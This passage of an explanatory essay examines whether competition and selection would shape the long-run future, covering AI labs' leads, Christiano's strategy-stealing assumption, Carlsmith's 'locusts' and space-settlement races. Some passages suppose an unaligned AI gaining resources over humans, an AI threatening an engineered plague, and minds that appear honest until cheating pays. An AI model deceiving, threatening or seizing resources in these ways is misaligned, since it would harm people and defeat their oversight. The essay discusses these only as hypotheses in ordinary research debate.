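Hanson's prediction that information would leak has held up well for these methods. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. AlphaEvolve has been on general sale since July 2026, according to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), so Google's competitors can try it.

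The lead in AI models is also short. One measure is the lag between the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. The research group Epoch AI found that this lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

Other estimates vary with the tests used. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. It put the smallest gap at around January 2025, but *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, found the widest gap, 9.8 months, in December 2024. The narrowest gap on that index was 2.2 months. None of these figures includes models that companies have built but not released, so the true lead may be longer.

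Even so, several developers are within a year of the leader, and no company has used AI research to pull steadily ahead. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep getting better at more valuable tasks. This looks much more like Hanson's picture than Yudkowsky's. But it is weaker evidence about what would happen after Yudkowsky's threshold, since he expected AI to depend on human researchers until then.

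### When speed ends competition

The value of a three-month lead depends on how much the leader can improve in three months. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 19% more capable than its rivals. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, more than 8,000 times. Faster growth could therefore give the leader an overwhelming advantage even if rivals copy every advance three months late. Short leads today don't rule out a decisive lead later, unless rivals also copy faster as progress speeds up.

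An advantage of that size would end competition only if the leader could use it against its rivals. The leader might buy most of the world's AI chips, disable other developers' computers or win a war. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* includes unevenly accelerating growth among the possible routes to world conquest. Ending competition would be harder if the leader still needed its rivals' factories or customers, or if those rivals could survive in markets it didn't enter.

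Otherwise, rapid improvement makes competition faster without ending it. By the share rule, only the ratio between competitors matters. If two firms both double their systems' efficiency, their shares stay the same, but a firm that skipped the improvement would have lost share. Each has to keep improving to maintain its share, and may have to accept changes it would rather have avoided. Assadi calls the possible result an "evolutionary future", a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

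Very fast change can also interrupt selection. Assadi points out that when technology keeps changing, the institutions and practices that suit one stage may not have time to spread before the next begins. For instance, a type with a 10% advantage that starts at 1% of the population reaches only 2.6% after ten generations. If conditions change then, it may lose its advantage. Selection could catch up if progress later slowed. It could also keep pace with rapid progress among digital minds that copied themselves often enough, because it depends on the number of generations between changes, not the number of years.

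Even a complete victory by one system might not end selection permanently. Yudkowsky compared the rise of a self-improving AI to the first molecule that copied itself, from which he thought all life on Earth descends. But the molecule's success started natural selection. As he noted, few copies of the original molecule are still around, because its descendants varied and the better replicators took over. A victorious AI could avoid being replaced in this way by remaining a single mind, or by giving its copies the same goals and making sure they kept them. If it sent out copies that went on rewriting themselves independently, they would replace its old rivals as a new population on which selection could act.

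## Whether far-sighted agents can match pure replicators

Unless one mind defeats all the others and stays united, many lineages will go on competing for the same resources. Some might be pure replicators, agents that use everything they have to make more of their own kind. Others might be what Bostrom calls eudaemonic agents, which keep consciousness and activities they value for their own sake. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, argues that pure replicators would not necessarily win, even though they seem to have a decisive advantage because whatever a rival spends on music or friendship it can't spend on growth. An agent that wants there to be music in a million years has as much reason to grow now as a pure replicator has. It can save, expand and defend itself in the same way, and make the music later.

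### Selection for patience

Christiano's *Why might the future be good?* (2013) describes one agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people and another that wants to fill it with copies of itself. The first would gather resources as eagerly as the second, or join with others to stop the second's expansion, and only afterwards use its share for happy people. If the two compete equally well, selection favours neither aim, because both leave equally many successors.

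Selection can still favor agents who care about the distant future over those who don't. Suppose two families both earn 5% a year on their wealth. One spends three-fifths of its returns, so its wealth grows by 2% a year, while the other spends one-fifth and grows its wealth by 4%. If the thriftier family starts with only 1% of their combined wealth, it has more than 99% after 500 years.

Christiano expected the same pattern outside finance. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it, and in politics they will try to shape lasting institutions instead of winning this year's disputes. He concluded that selection favours patience, and that wishes about one's own near future will gradually lose influence. Hansson and Stuart had also found that selection works against impatience, but in their model everyone ends up with the preferences that maximise fitness. Christiano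 thought that many final aims could survive if the agents who held them were patient enough.

Life so far hasn't worked this way. Animals want food and sex for their own sake, not as steps towards a distant goal. Christiano attributed this to two limitations. The first is that animals, including humans, rarely work backwards from remote consequences, so evolution had to give them drives that lead directly to offspring. Similarly, organisations that value expansion for its own sake expand more easily than those that want it only as a means. The second is that humans can't reliably pass on their values. A founder who wants a charity to last must hire staff, whose values slowly pull it back towards those of the general population. Christiano thought machine intelligence could remove both limitations.

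A commenter on the post objected that people might not know how to build far-sighted agents with stable values until competition had already changed a great deal, and that the first such agents might be too inefficient to survive against cruder designs. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future seemed weak in the long run, unless it won some irreversible victory first. He thought people would probably manage the transition, but put the probability below 90%.

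Even if patient agents prevail, it is unclear which long-term aims they will have. Christiano thought people's wishes for the distant future were mostly moral. He expected a mixture of everyone's long-term preferences to be perhaps ten times worse than his own by his own standards, but probably not a thousand times worse. *Should we expect the future to be good* challenges this optimism, arguing that people with our values may not gain disproportionate influence even without fanatics to compete with, and may fail to make the future good even if they gain it. Fanatics are a serious problem for Christiano's view, because someone who would sacrifice everything for a cruel or pointless goal in the far future is as patient as any philanthropist.

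### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano's idea is usually called the strategy-stealing assumption, after a proof about games. In noughts and crosses, an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if playing second. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

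In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano applied similar reasoning to a world that people share with an unaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Suppose the AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the rest. If the humans divide into 99 equal groups, and each competes as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence over the future as the AI, leaving humans with 99% in total.

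The argument assumes that for any strategy the AI could use, a group of similar size could use an equivalent one to gain about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it. Money is the easiest case, because an aligned AI can make the same investments as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different account.

Christiano treated the assumption as a plausible starting point and spent much of the post on ways it could fail. He thought the most important of these was the difficulty of alignment. If every capable AI ended up wanting paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for people who wanted paperclips. Agents with simple aims might also find it easier to explain those aims and organise around them. His other exceptions included human fragility, threats, recklessness, values that change between generations, and people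 who care mainly about the near term.

In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, examines the problem that would remain if alignment were solved. He distinguishes the labour an agent uses from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard for their children, the guard's strength serves the parents' values. Similarly, human labour could become almost worthless while human values remained competitive, if capable AI systems worked on behalf of those values.

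Carlsmith then distinguishes two kinds of harmful competition. In an arms race, both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere. Because both want to stop, he is fairly optimistic that better ways of making and keeping commitments would help. The second kind is harder to solve and arises when an agent's values give it an advantage. He imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn an entire galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy slightly sooner. An agent that wanted paperclips would gladly agree to ban this, since it leaves less material for paperclips, but a locust would have no reason to agree.

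A patient pure replicator is not a locust by this test. If it cares how many copies exist in the end, waste reduces that number, so it can bargain with a music lover over how to avoid the waste. Such a bargain is impossible only with an agent that values speed or consumption for its own sake.

Carlsmith conceded to a questioner that his example was slightly unfair, because for almost any set of values one can invent a rival designed to beat it. Whether competition would actually produce locusts is a separate question, but he thinks there is a steady pressure in that direction, since an agent may gain a small advantage each time it begins to value power or growth for its own sake.

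One reader of the talk suggested that people disagree partly because they use "values" to mean two things: the habits by which a creature or culture survives, and goals that may have nothing to do with survival. Strategy-stealing protects only the goals. A lineage that values daily leisure must give it up to keep pace with rivals. It can still aim for leisure eventually, but its members have to live much like pure replicators in the meantime.

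### What a small handicap costs

A lineage that guards a separate aim will probably grow a little more slowly than one that doesn't. Suppose a rival grows exponentially at rate g and the lineage grows at (1 − d)g, where d is its handicap. By the time the rival has grown by a factor of G, the lineage has grown by a factor of G^(1−d). Dividing the first by the second gives

loss of relative size = G^d

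Small differences in d have very different results when growth continues for long enough:

| Handicap | Loss after the rival grows 10^10-fold | Loss after the rival grows 10^40-fold | Lineage's share after 10^40-fold growth, from an equal start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.02 times | 1.1 times | 48% |
| 1% | 1.3 times | 2.5 times | 28% |
| 5% | 3.2 times | 100 times | 1% |
| 10% | 10 times | 10,000 times | 0.01% |

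Growth by a factor of 10^40 is about 133 doublings. It would take some 2,000 years if the rival doubled every 15 years, and 11 years if it doubled every month. To lose less than half of its relative size over that much growth, the lineage must keep its handicap below 0.75%.

Starting size and the timing of a handicap also matter. A lineage that begins with 99% of all resources and has a 1% handicap still has over 97% at the end. A 10% handicap that lasts only for the rival's first ten doublings halves the lineage's size relative to its rival, and the ratio stops falling once the handicap ends.

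Spending can be part of the handicap d. A lineage that spends 1% of its returns on music and reinvests the rest has a 1% handicap, but if it postpones the music, it has no such handicap until it starts spending. Christiano's argument is strongest for an agent that loses nothing by postponing its aim.

The loss is also only relative, since even with a 10% handicap the lineage has grown 10^36-fold and could support far more music than before if it kept what it had. It would face ruin only if the rival could use its greater size to seize the lineage's resources, or if both needed the same fixed supply. One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80% likely that whoever first reached resources in space could defend them easily, and so expected unrestrained competition with locusts to waste only about a fifth of the future's value. But easy defence helps only with resources that the lineage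 has already reached.

The formula treats the handicap as constant, which it might not be. Carlsmith notes that a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land, so there may be no single ranking of competitors. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), points to plankton, which compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean yet remain extremely diverse. One reason is that as a successful type spreads, other species gain more by specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks. If a type has a 10% advantage when rare, and this falls steadily to a 10% disadvantage as the type takes over, its share settles at half.

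This is good evidence against a future with only one kind of agent, but much weaker evidence that any particular aim would survive. Each species of plankton still has only the traits that natural selection favors or tolerates in its niche.

### Values that forbid useful tactics

Some agents refuse to do things that would help them win. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that won't lie, cheat or steal, competing against a paperclip maximiser that will. The most efficient economy might also depend on exploited and miserable workers. An agent that most wanted to prevent suffering could not copy this economy without causing suffering.

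An agent that judged actions only by their total results might choose exploitation anyway. If exploitation made growth 10% faster, after 10^40-fold growth the agent would have 10,000 times the resources it would have had otherwise, perhaps enough to outweigh the earlier harm by its own standards. An agent that regarded the prohibition as absolute would reject this reasoning and fall behind. Carlsmith observes that the strategy-stealing assumption comes from a tradition of thinking mostly about results, so it fits some moral views much better than others. Even on the views it fits, the compromise looks poor if the period of competition contains most of the lives that will ever be lived.

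Moral restraint can also be an advantage. Millidge argues that competition produced human kindness and fairness, because groups that cooperate defeat individuals who don't. On this account, anger at cheats helps keep cooperation stable. He expects competing AI systems to develop similar values, provided they have roughly equal power, gain from trade, meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved.

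He adds limited computing power as a less obvious condition. A rule such as "never steal" saves an agent from working out in each case whether theft would benefit it. A mind that could easily work this out might still cooperate almost all the time, but it would not need the rule. It would look honest to others until it could cheat profitably and safely.

Hanson gives more weight to such occasions. In *The past and future of good and evil*, he says that human foragers enforced norms to prevent dangerous competition, but evolved mostly under pressure to evade them. They became cleverer by learning to appear helpful to the whole group while conspiring with allies. He thinks the strongest selection has usually occurred in these harsh, norm-breaking parts of life.

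The two accounts are compatible because following a norm benefits an agent only when others can detect violations. Honesty might be more advantageous among minds that could inspect one another's code than it has ever been among humans. An agent gains from being known to keep its promises to partners who can reward or punish it. But it gets no such benefit from compassion towards beings too weak to do either, so competition is more likely to preserve fairness among equals than concern for the powerless.

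### Agents who care about the near term

Most people care more about their own lives and families than about the next million years. Christiano suggested counting only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. For example, suppose humans control 99% of resources but devote only a tenth of their share to long-term aims, while an unaligned AI devotes all of its 1%. Long-term human aims then start with 9.9% of resources against the AI's 1%, and end up with about 91% of the future instead of 99%. Christiano called this a one-time advantage for the AI, because the two sides grow equally fast afterwards.

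That is correct if the short-term spenders drop out and only the investors remain. If every investor also has to pay for a comfortable life, the cost recurs each year and may reduce their growth rate. The long-run effect then depends largely on whether people can have enough. A family that receives $1 million a year in returns and spends $100,000 of it has a 10% handicap. Once its returns have grown a hundredfold, the same spending is a handicap of only 0.1%, but the handicap stays at 10% if the family's spending keeps pace with its wealth. Wishes that people can satisfy at a fixed cost therefore put them at little disadvantage, even in a very long competition.

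The computer engineer Wei Dai objected, in a comment on Christiano's post, that people's present long-term preferences might be the wrong ones to count. On reflection, people might wish they had given the distant future far more weight, and by then they might have lost much of it. Dai also argued that an AI that respected its owner's short-sighted choices would compete badly against one that planned ahead for itself. Christiano answered that he had in mind an AI that would gather resources for its owner and leave the owner in control of them, not one that would carry out narrow instructions. But he shared the worry about bad choices. People might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time, and the remaining humans would have no way to recover those resources.

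### Threats and reckless gambles

An agent with something to protect can be vulnerable in ways that its rival isn't. Suppose 99% of agents want one thing and 1% want another. Christiano pointed out that the minority could threaten to destroy the world unless it received half. The majority would gain little from making the same threat, because it already expects nearly everything. Human bodies create another weakness. An AI that cared only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, which would do no direct harm to machines.

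Pure replicators would be vulnerable to threats of destruction, since they want their copies to survive. A replicator that threatened to destroy the world would be threatening everything it valued, so its opponents might reasonably assume it was bluffing. It does have one clear advantage, because nobody can extort it by threatening to torture prisoners or ruin works of art.

A known policy of never giving in to threats would discourage agents that made them only for gain, but it wouldn't stop an agent that had bound itself in advance to carry out its threat, or one that preferred destruction to a small share. Readers of Carlsmith's talk discussed the extreme case of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of the present state of space that would spread outwards and destroy whatever it reached. One of them put the chance that agents could trigger it at around 40%. If they could, someone with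 very few resources might be able to destroy everything, and safety would require policing everywhere.

Christiano also worried about agents that don't care whether the world survives, because they can use productive but dangerous strategies that more careful agents must avoid. As Hanson showed for uploads, selection does not favour lineages that repeatedly risk their own ruin. But selection does not weed out recklessness when the losses fall on everyone. If a reckless lineage gains 10% in growth from a technology that has a one in a thousand chance each year of killing it and all its competitors, it will pull steadily ahead in every history where anyone survives.

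### Keeping an aim through a long wait

A lineage that saves for a thousand generations must still have the same goals at the end. Christiano observed that a sixteenth-century noble with precise wishes about our century had almost no way to make them happen. Error correction and stored copies could make digital minds far more reliable at this, but selection would do little to preserve their goals while they saved.

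A postponed aim has no effect on reproduction. Two lineages that invest in the same way leave the same number of successors, even if one is saving for music and the other has forgotten why it saves. Selection normally removes harmful mutations, but it can't remove a change that doesn't reduce fitness. If 1% of the lineages that still have their original aim lose it in each generation, about 37% still have it after 100 generations, and fewer than one in 20,000 after 1,000.

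Guarding its aim may also slow an agent's growth. Assadi compares unused goals to the legs of whales' ancestors, which disappeared once they served no purpose. Carlsmith points out that an agent indifferent to what its successors value doesn't have to spend resources checking them. If the checks reduced growth by 0.1%, the loss would probably be modest even after 133 doublings, judging by the table above. If they required the agent to forgo every improvement it didn't fully understand, the loss could be many times larger.

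Greater intelligence would not necessarily solve the problem. In an interview for Forethought's *Consciousness and competition*, Carlsmith considers the possibility that there are moral truths any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover, and compares them to mathematics. Minds that are right about mathematics tend to be more powerful, but if mistakes in one branch made minds more powerful, strong enough selection could produce minds with a blind spot for that branch. Selection could also produce minds with moral blind spots wherever acting on moral knowledge put them at a disadvantage.

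Competition could therefore change the future even if it later stopped. Assadi warns that agents who became free to choose might choose according to values that competition had already altered. Much would then depend on how long the competition had lasted and how strong it had been.

### When to stop saving

A perfectly patient agent has trouble deciding when to spend its resources. If they double each century, it can give one concert now or two in a hundred years, when it will face the same choice again. As long as growth continues and the agent doesn't care when the concerts take place, it always does better by waiting, so it never gives a concert and, from the outside, can't be distinguished from a pure replicator.

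Physical limits on growth would eventually remove this reason to wait, but might not end competition. In a world with no unclaimed resources, a lineage that leaves 1% fewer successors per generation than its rivals falls from half of the population to about one in a million in 1,375 generations. It can safely use resources for other things only if defence requires few of them or if someone enforces an agreement to stop competing.

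Lineages would also disagree about when that time had come. Suppose two of them double their resources every century, and one decides after 1,000 years that it is safe to stop growing. The other keeps growing for another 1,000 years and ends up about 1,000 times as large. If the first lineage was wrong, it may not survive to correct the mistake. Selection would favour lineages that were slow to believe the competition was over, including those that never did.

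Hanson agrees that competition should eventually favour patience. In *Long Views Are Coming*, he ranks the day when the dominant actors take a long view among the most important future dates. But he expects selection to go further and favour agents that directly want many descendants in the very long run. Evolution gave humans separate desires, such as those for food, sex and status, which led to descendants under ancestral conditions. These desires can fail to do so when conditions change, as the desire for sex did after the invention of contraception. An agent that understood its circumstances and directly wanted descendants would look for a new way to have them.

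This convincingly explains why a direct and patient wish for descendants would beat our present desires. It is less convincing against other patient aims, because an agent that wanted music in a million years would also adapt to contraception, or to any other change that threatened its influence. The direct wish has an advantage only where the two agents would act differently. An agent with that wish has no separate aim to protect and never has a reason to stop competing too early.

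Even that advantage depends on what the agent counts as a descendant. If it requires its successors to resemble it closely, it has to spend resources on checks and refuse some useful changes, just as the music lover does. If it accepts any successor that multiplies, it can skip the checks and keep the useful changes, but its descendants may end up with nothing in common with it.

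## Selection at the edge of space settlement

Competition would be harder to restrain among settlers at other stars than on Earth, where people can see and reach their rivals. If a settlement 1,000 light-years away abandoned its founders' values, the founders would hear about it 1,000 years later at the earliest, and anyone they sent to intervene would need at least another 1,000 years to get there. Whoever reached an empty star first could also use its resources to launch the next ships. Lineages could therefore spread unsupervised, which makes space settlement the hardest case for anyone who expects selection to end.

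### When settlers escape control

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 book chapter about life a million years from now, Hanson explains that while the home system is still getting richer and inventing better ships, it can overtake settlers who break its rules. Distance alone would therefore not free them from control. If the rule-breakers leave at half the speed of light and a fleet that is 10% faster sets out 100 years later, the fleet makes up their 50-light-year lead in 1,000 years. Once technology stops improving, the fleet is no faster than the settlers and never catches them. Long-range weapons would be little help, because settlers could dodge them by changing course unpredictably.

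Between distant galaxies, settlers eventually lose even the ability to send messages home, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies apart at an increasing rate. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, considered a civilisation that spreads in all directions at a constant speed v, measured as a fraction of the speed of light. The share of its final volume from which new settlements can ever signal home is

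share in contact = 1 ÷ (1 + v)³

If settlement spreads at 26% of the speed of light, the founders could eventually learn what happened in half of the settled region. That share falls to about 30% at half the speed of light and to one-eighth close to the speed of light. The founders could never learn about or correct what happened in the rest.

*The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) suggests that settlements isolated by long travel times may also put less effort into long programmes of expansion, and that interstellar ships could be prohibitively expensive anyway. However, *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out that cultural isolation does not reduce population pressure to emigrate. The frontier keeps moving as long as some settlements continue to expand.

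### What the fastest settlers do

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked what kind of behaviour would win a race among such settlers. He pictured oases, such as stars, separated by almost empty space. A seed lands at an oasis, grows into a colony and launches more seeds. Hanson later imagined that a seed could be anywhere from the size of a pollen grain to the size of a battleship.

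The model assumes that settlers' values differ or can change, and that each colony makes its own decisions. In the model, nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it belongs to whoever lands first. The model also assumes that technology has stopped improving and that the race has gone on long enough for the fastest lineages to take the lead.

Each colony chooses how long to stay, how many seeds to launch, how far and how fast to send them, and how well to protect them against collisions. Two quantities decide how its lineage fares:

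frontier speed = distance of each flight ÷ (time at each oasis + time in flight)

surviving seeds = resources ÷ (cost of one seed × number launched for each survivor)

Suppose all seeds fly 50 light-years at half the speed of light, which takes 100 years. One lineage spends 100 years at each oasis and can then launch enough seeds for ten to survive. Another leaves after 50 years, with a tenth of the resources the first had at launch, and only one of its seeds survives. The first lineage advances at 25% of the speed of light and the second at 33%, so after 100,000 years the second is more than 8,000 light-years ahead. The first has far more offspring per colony, but they keep arriving at oases that are already occupied.

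In Hanson's model, each colony at a stable frontier has on average exactly one seed that survives to found another colony. This is because a colony with two surviving seeds has resources to spare, and a lineage that spent them on speed would pull ahead and become the new frontier.

Selection favours some delay before leaving, because a colony that is still growing fast can gain by waiting and then flying farther with fewer stops. If the risk of an accident is the same for every light-year, frontier settlers launch only after their colony's growth has begun to slow. They also spend heavily on protecting their seeds. If only one plain seed in a trillion survives a flight, halving the risk per light-year raises that to one in a million, so it would be worth spending up to a million times as many resources on each seed.

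A frontier lineage has no further use for an oasis after launching from it, so it uses whatever allows the fastest growth and neglects the consequences for the oasis. Hanson compared this to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers would be perfectly patient about investments whose returns kept up with the frontier, but would discount anything that fell behind it.

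In the later chapter, Hanson says life at the frontier would be about as hard as life is for most wild animals, with few luxuries, though he thinks the inhabitants could still find it worthwhile. He gives his assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

### The cost of carrying another aim

Shulman replied in 2012 with a post on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium, *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to expand at about the same time: the Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with people leading rich, happy lives, and the Locusts, who want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could expand almost exactly as fast and turn to making people happy afterwards. Christiano's later strategy-stealing assumption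 rests on the same idea, but Shulman also estimated how much the Eudaimonians would lose in a race.

A probe able to build copies of itself at a distant star would need an enormous amount of data for navigation and engineering. Shulman guessed that instructions to produce happy lives later might increase this data by one part in a billion. Because data would be a small part of the probe's mass, he thought the added instructions might slow the probe by only a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians, who carry these instructions, would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind rivals who don't, much less than the random delays any fleet would suffer.

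The handicap has to be very small, because slowness does more harm in a race than in ordinary growth. If the two civilisations start 10 light-years apart and the Eudaimonians are 1% slower, the Locusts can fly around them and be first to reach everything more than about 1,000 light-years away. The Eudaimonians keep their half of the universe only if they fall less than 10 light-years behind over the whole journey. By Olson's figures, nothing that leaves today can reach a galaxy now more than 16.6 billion light-years away. The Eudaimonians' handicap can therefore be at most about one part in 1.7 billion, and Shulman's trillionth is well below that.

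In a universe with unlimited room, even a disadvantage of one part in a trillion would eventually be fatal. Shulman's argument therefore depends on the reachable universe being finite, which limits how long selection can act.

His estimate covers only the weight of the instructions. Suppose the Eudaimonians also spend an extra day at each stop checking that new probes share their aims. Over a billion light-years, they would lose three days if they stopped three times, but if they stopped every 10 light-years, they would make 100 million stops and lose about 270,000 years, enough for the Locusts to win easily.

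The dispute therefore depends heavily on how far a probe can fly without stopping. In 2008 Hanson assumed that no seed could quickly and reliably travel a million light-years in one voyage. A lineage that advances 50 light-years at a time needs 2,000 generations just to cross a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide, and selection can change it a great deal over that many generations.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, proposed sending probes from our own solar system directly to every reachable galaxy. They reasoned that a probe that can remain inert between stars can probably remain inert for the longer journey between galaxies. The launches would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in six hours. Each probe would carry a self-copying machine of about 30 grams, including a few grams of data, plus the fuel to slow down. Adding a billionth to the data would add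 roughly a ten-billionth to the machine's mass. If the extra mass slowed the probe in the same proportion, the Eudaimonians would still fall less than two light-years behind.

Nobody has sent a working machine even to the nearest star, so the number of stops a lineage would make is uncertain. If direct flights between galaxies are possible, a lineage that makes them would outpace one that hops from star to star. Selection for speed would then favour long flights, which leave few generations for further selection.

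### How much fuel a race would burn

Even if the Eudaimonians keep pace, the race could consume much of what they hoped to use later. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculated how much speed settlers can buy by burning more of their resources. If a share f of the available mass becomes probes, and perfect engines turn the rest into energy to launch them, then

speed = speed of light × √(1 − f²)

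Burning half of the mass gives 87% of the speed of light, burning 90% gives 99.5%, and burning 99% adds only about another half a per cent. But that difference is decisive over a billion light-years, so diminishing returns alone would not stop competitors from burning more.

Dust and radiation set a firmer limit on speed, because a probe that goes too fast can't survive what it hits. Once both sides travel at the highest safe speed, more fuel is no advantage. Settlers need surprisingly little space to reach that speed, since harvesting a region 100 times as wide gives each probe a million times as much energy. Sandberg concluded that the fuel needed for speed is very small compared with the resources within reach.

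He allowed for one kind of race that could use up almost any amount of resources. When neither side can go faster, each can launch extra probes on the slim chance that the other's will fail on the way. Shulman described the Locusts doing something similar behind the frontier, dismantling solar systems to build rockets with a one in ten trillion chance of catching up. The Eudaimonians would copy such tactics only while the expected gain in territory exceeded the loss. As the universe filled up, there would be less left to win, so they could stop long before the Locusts did.

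In a comment on the post, Hanson agreed that a patient group controlling much of the initial frontier could end up with much of the unburned space. But he said the group would need a lot of foresight and self-control to compete as aggressively as everyone else and then switch. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

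This is a good answer if the program stays intact. Shulman expected error correction to make meaningful mutations far rarer in probes than in living things. However, *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) argues that small inaccuracies in cutting, welding and assembly could build up over generations even if the software never changed. Such faults would more likely break a probe than give it new aims, so they threaten the expansion itself more than the Eudaimonians' plan for it.

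Errors in the software would be more dangerous. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes how probes built only to explore might gradually produce destructive offspring. Some could prey on other probes. Engineers might program probes not to attack their own kind, but *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) predicts that mutation would keep producing new predators, much as cells sometimes become cancerous despite the body's safeguards.

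Predators would have trouble stopping the expansion. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) points out that predators that arise to the east of the starting point can't catch probes heading west before those probes reach the edge of the galaxy. Predators could do more damage to the settlements left behind.

### The interior

Most settled space would lie behind the frontier. If the frontier zone is the outer 1% of a sphere's radius, it contains about 3% of the volume. The other 97% matters more to anyone who cares about the total number of happy lives.

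In 1998 Hanson expected settlers who fell behind to keep heading for the frontier instead of building stable civilisations. Earlier arrivals would already have taken the best oases, leaving them the worse ones. If all the stragglers moved on, the interior would contain little except abandoned colonies, the wreckage of failed seeds, and resources that took too long to exploit.

Hanson suggested that such a wave of settlement might once have passed through our part of the universe. This would explain why a survey of 230 stars like the Sun found none with surrounding matter that intercepted as much as 1% of its light. But he acknowledged that the sky would also look empty if hardly any star system ever started such a wave, so the survey is weak evidence for his model.

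By 2008 Hanson thought a few settlers who stayed put would entirely change the interior. A lineage can keep its place at the frontier even if it occasionally leaves a tiny fraction of its resources behind. The settlers who remain can develop their oasis and then send seeds to deserted oases nearby. Sending seeds takes so many resources that even a moderately developed oasis could defend itself with fewer than an invasion would require, so the first group to settle down could keep its territory indefinitely.

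The interior would therefore belong to the lineages that left settlers behind. Suppose two lineages each hold half of the frontier, and one leaves permanent settlers at one oasis in 1,000 while the other does so at one in 100,000. If each group of settlers fills an equally large neighbourhood, the first lineage ends up with 99% of the interior. It might advance very slightly more slowly at the frontier, but it would have far more successors overall.

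Hanson expected the settlers' habits to be somewhat arbitrary, because the race selects only weakly against staying behind, whatever the reason. The Eudaimonians, who plan to stop racing once the frontier has moved on, could therefore persist, but so could a lineage that stays behind for a cruel or pointless purpose.

Among later generations in the interior, fast ships would lose much of their value once every oasis had an owner, and selection might favour lineages that used resources sparingly and lasted a long time. Copying could still drive incomes down to subsistence within a single oasis. But if defence took as few resources as Hanson assumed, the authorities there could limit copying without fearing invasion by poorer, more numerous neighbours.

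Security would also affect when settlers used their resources. Sandberg notes that using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10^30, since a given amount of energy can support far more computation in the colder universe of the distant future. Settlers who feared losing their energy to a rival would have a reason to use it early. He also warns that groups that lost contact before agreeing on good rules could waste resources on a huge scale, even though the flights would use few.

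### Which civilisations spread furthest

Selection could also act between civilisations that began on different planets. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, argues that some values make a civilisation more likely to take new territory, so civilisations with a lot of territory will tend to have those values. It calls this trivially true but treats the strength of the effect as much less certain.

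According to the essay, selection is likely to be stronger within a civilisation than between civilisations, because variants have more room to compete inside one. That changes if a civilisation fixes its values before the race to settle space begins. A group that settles space under a single authority might never expose its values to internal competition, leaving only selection between civilisations. One reader of the essay thought selection between civilisations would be extremely weak. Another suggested that with good enough engines, even a slightly expansionist civilisation would travel at nearly the speed of light, so a stronger drive to expand would gain it little.

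Shulman's argument also implies that many aims would spread about equally well. The values that mattered most would be those that made a civilisation stop expanding or refuse a step needed to expand. For example, a mind that cared only about its home planet might collect distant resources to protect it, but Olson points out that the mind would gain nothing from settlements that could never send anything back. If it spread at close to the speed of light, it would leave others seven-eighths of the volume it could have settled.

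Expansion would continue past that horizon if each settlement had its own reason to start another. Those reasons could differ completely from one galaxy to the next without slowing the spread. Selection at this scale would therefore favour a willingness to keep expanding, but it might have little effect on what else the settlers did.

A reader of *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* gave an example in which the most advanced technology requires programs that suffer. A civilisation that refused to create them would lose to one that was willing to, unless it could build the same technology another way. Nobody yet knows enough about the engineering to say whether it could.

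Some astronomers have argued that selection works against aggression and growth. Hanson quotes Carl Sagan and William Newman, who thought that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves with their weapons before settling much of the galaxy. He also quotes Michael Papagiannis, who expected only civilisations that gave up material growth to survive. Ćirković (2008) similarly argued in *Against the Empire* that advanced civilisations are more likely to become compact and efficient than to expand.

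These arguments may describe most civilisations, but those that stay at home leave the rest of space open to any that expand. Selection would favour restraint everywhere only if the danger destroyed every expansionist civilisation before its settlers had spread too widely for one war to kill them all.

Critics of confident forecasts accept that civilisations that expand quickly and survive long would occupy the most space, if any exist. They doubt that these civilisations would also transform their surroundings or suppress newcomers. Large construction projects might slow expansion, and visible ones might attract rivals or look hostile to them. A civilisation that wanted to keep spreading after it met others might do better by coexisting with them, which would favour leaving little trace. The critics admit that this is speculative too, but each trait added to a forecast makes it less likely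 to be true. If a forecast depends on five independent assumptions, each 70% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 17%.

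## Whether a world order could stop selection

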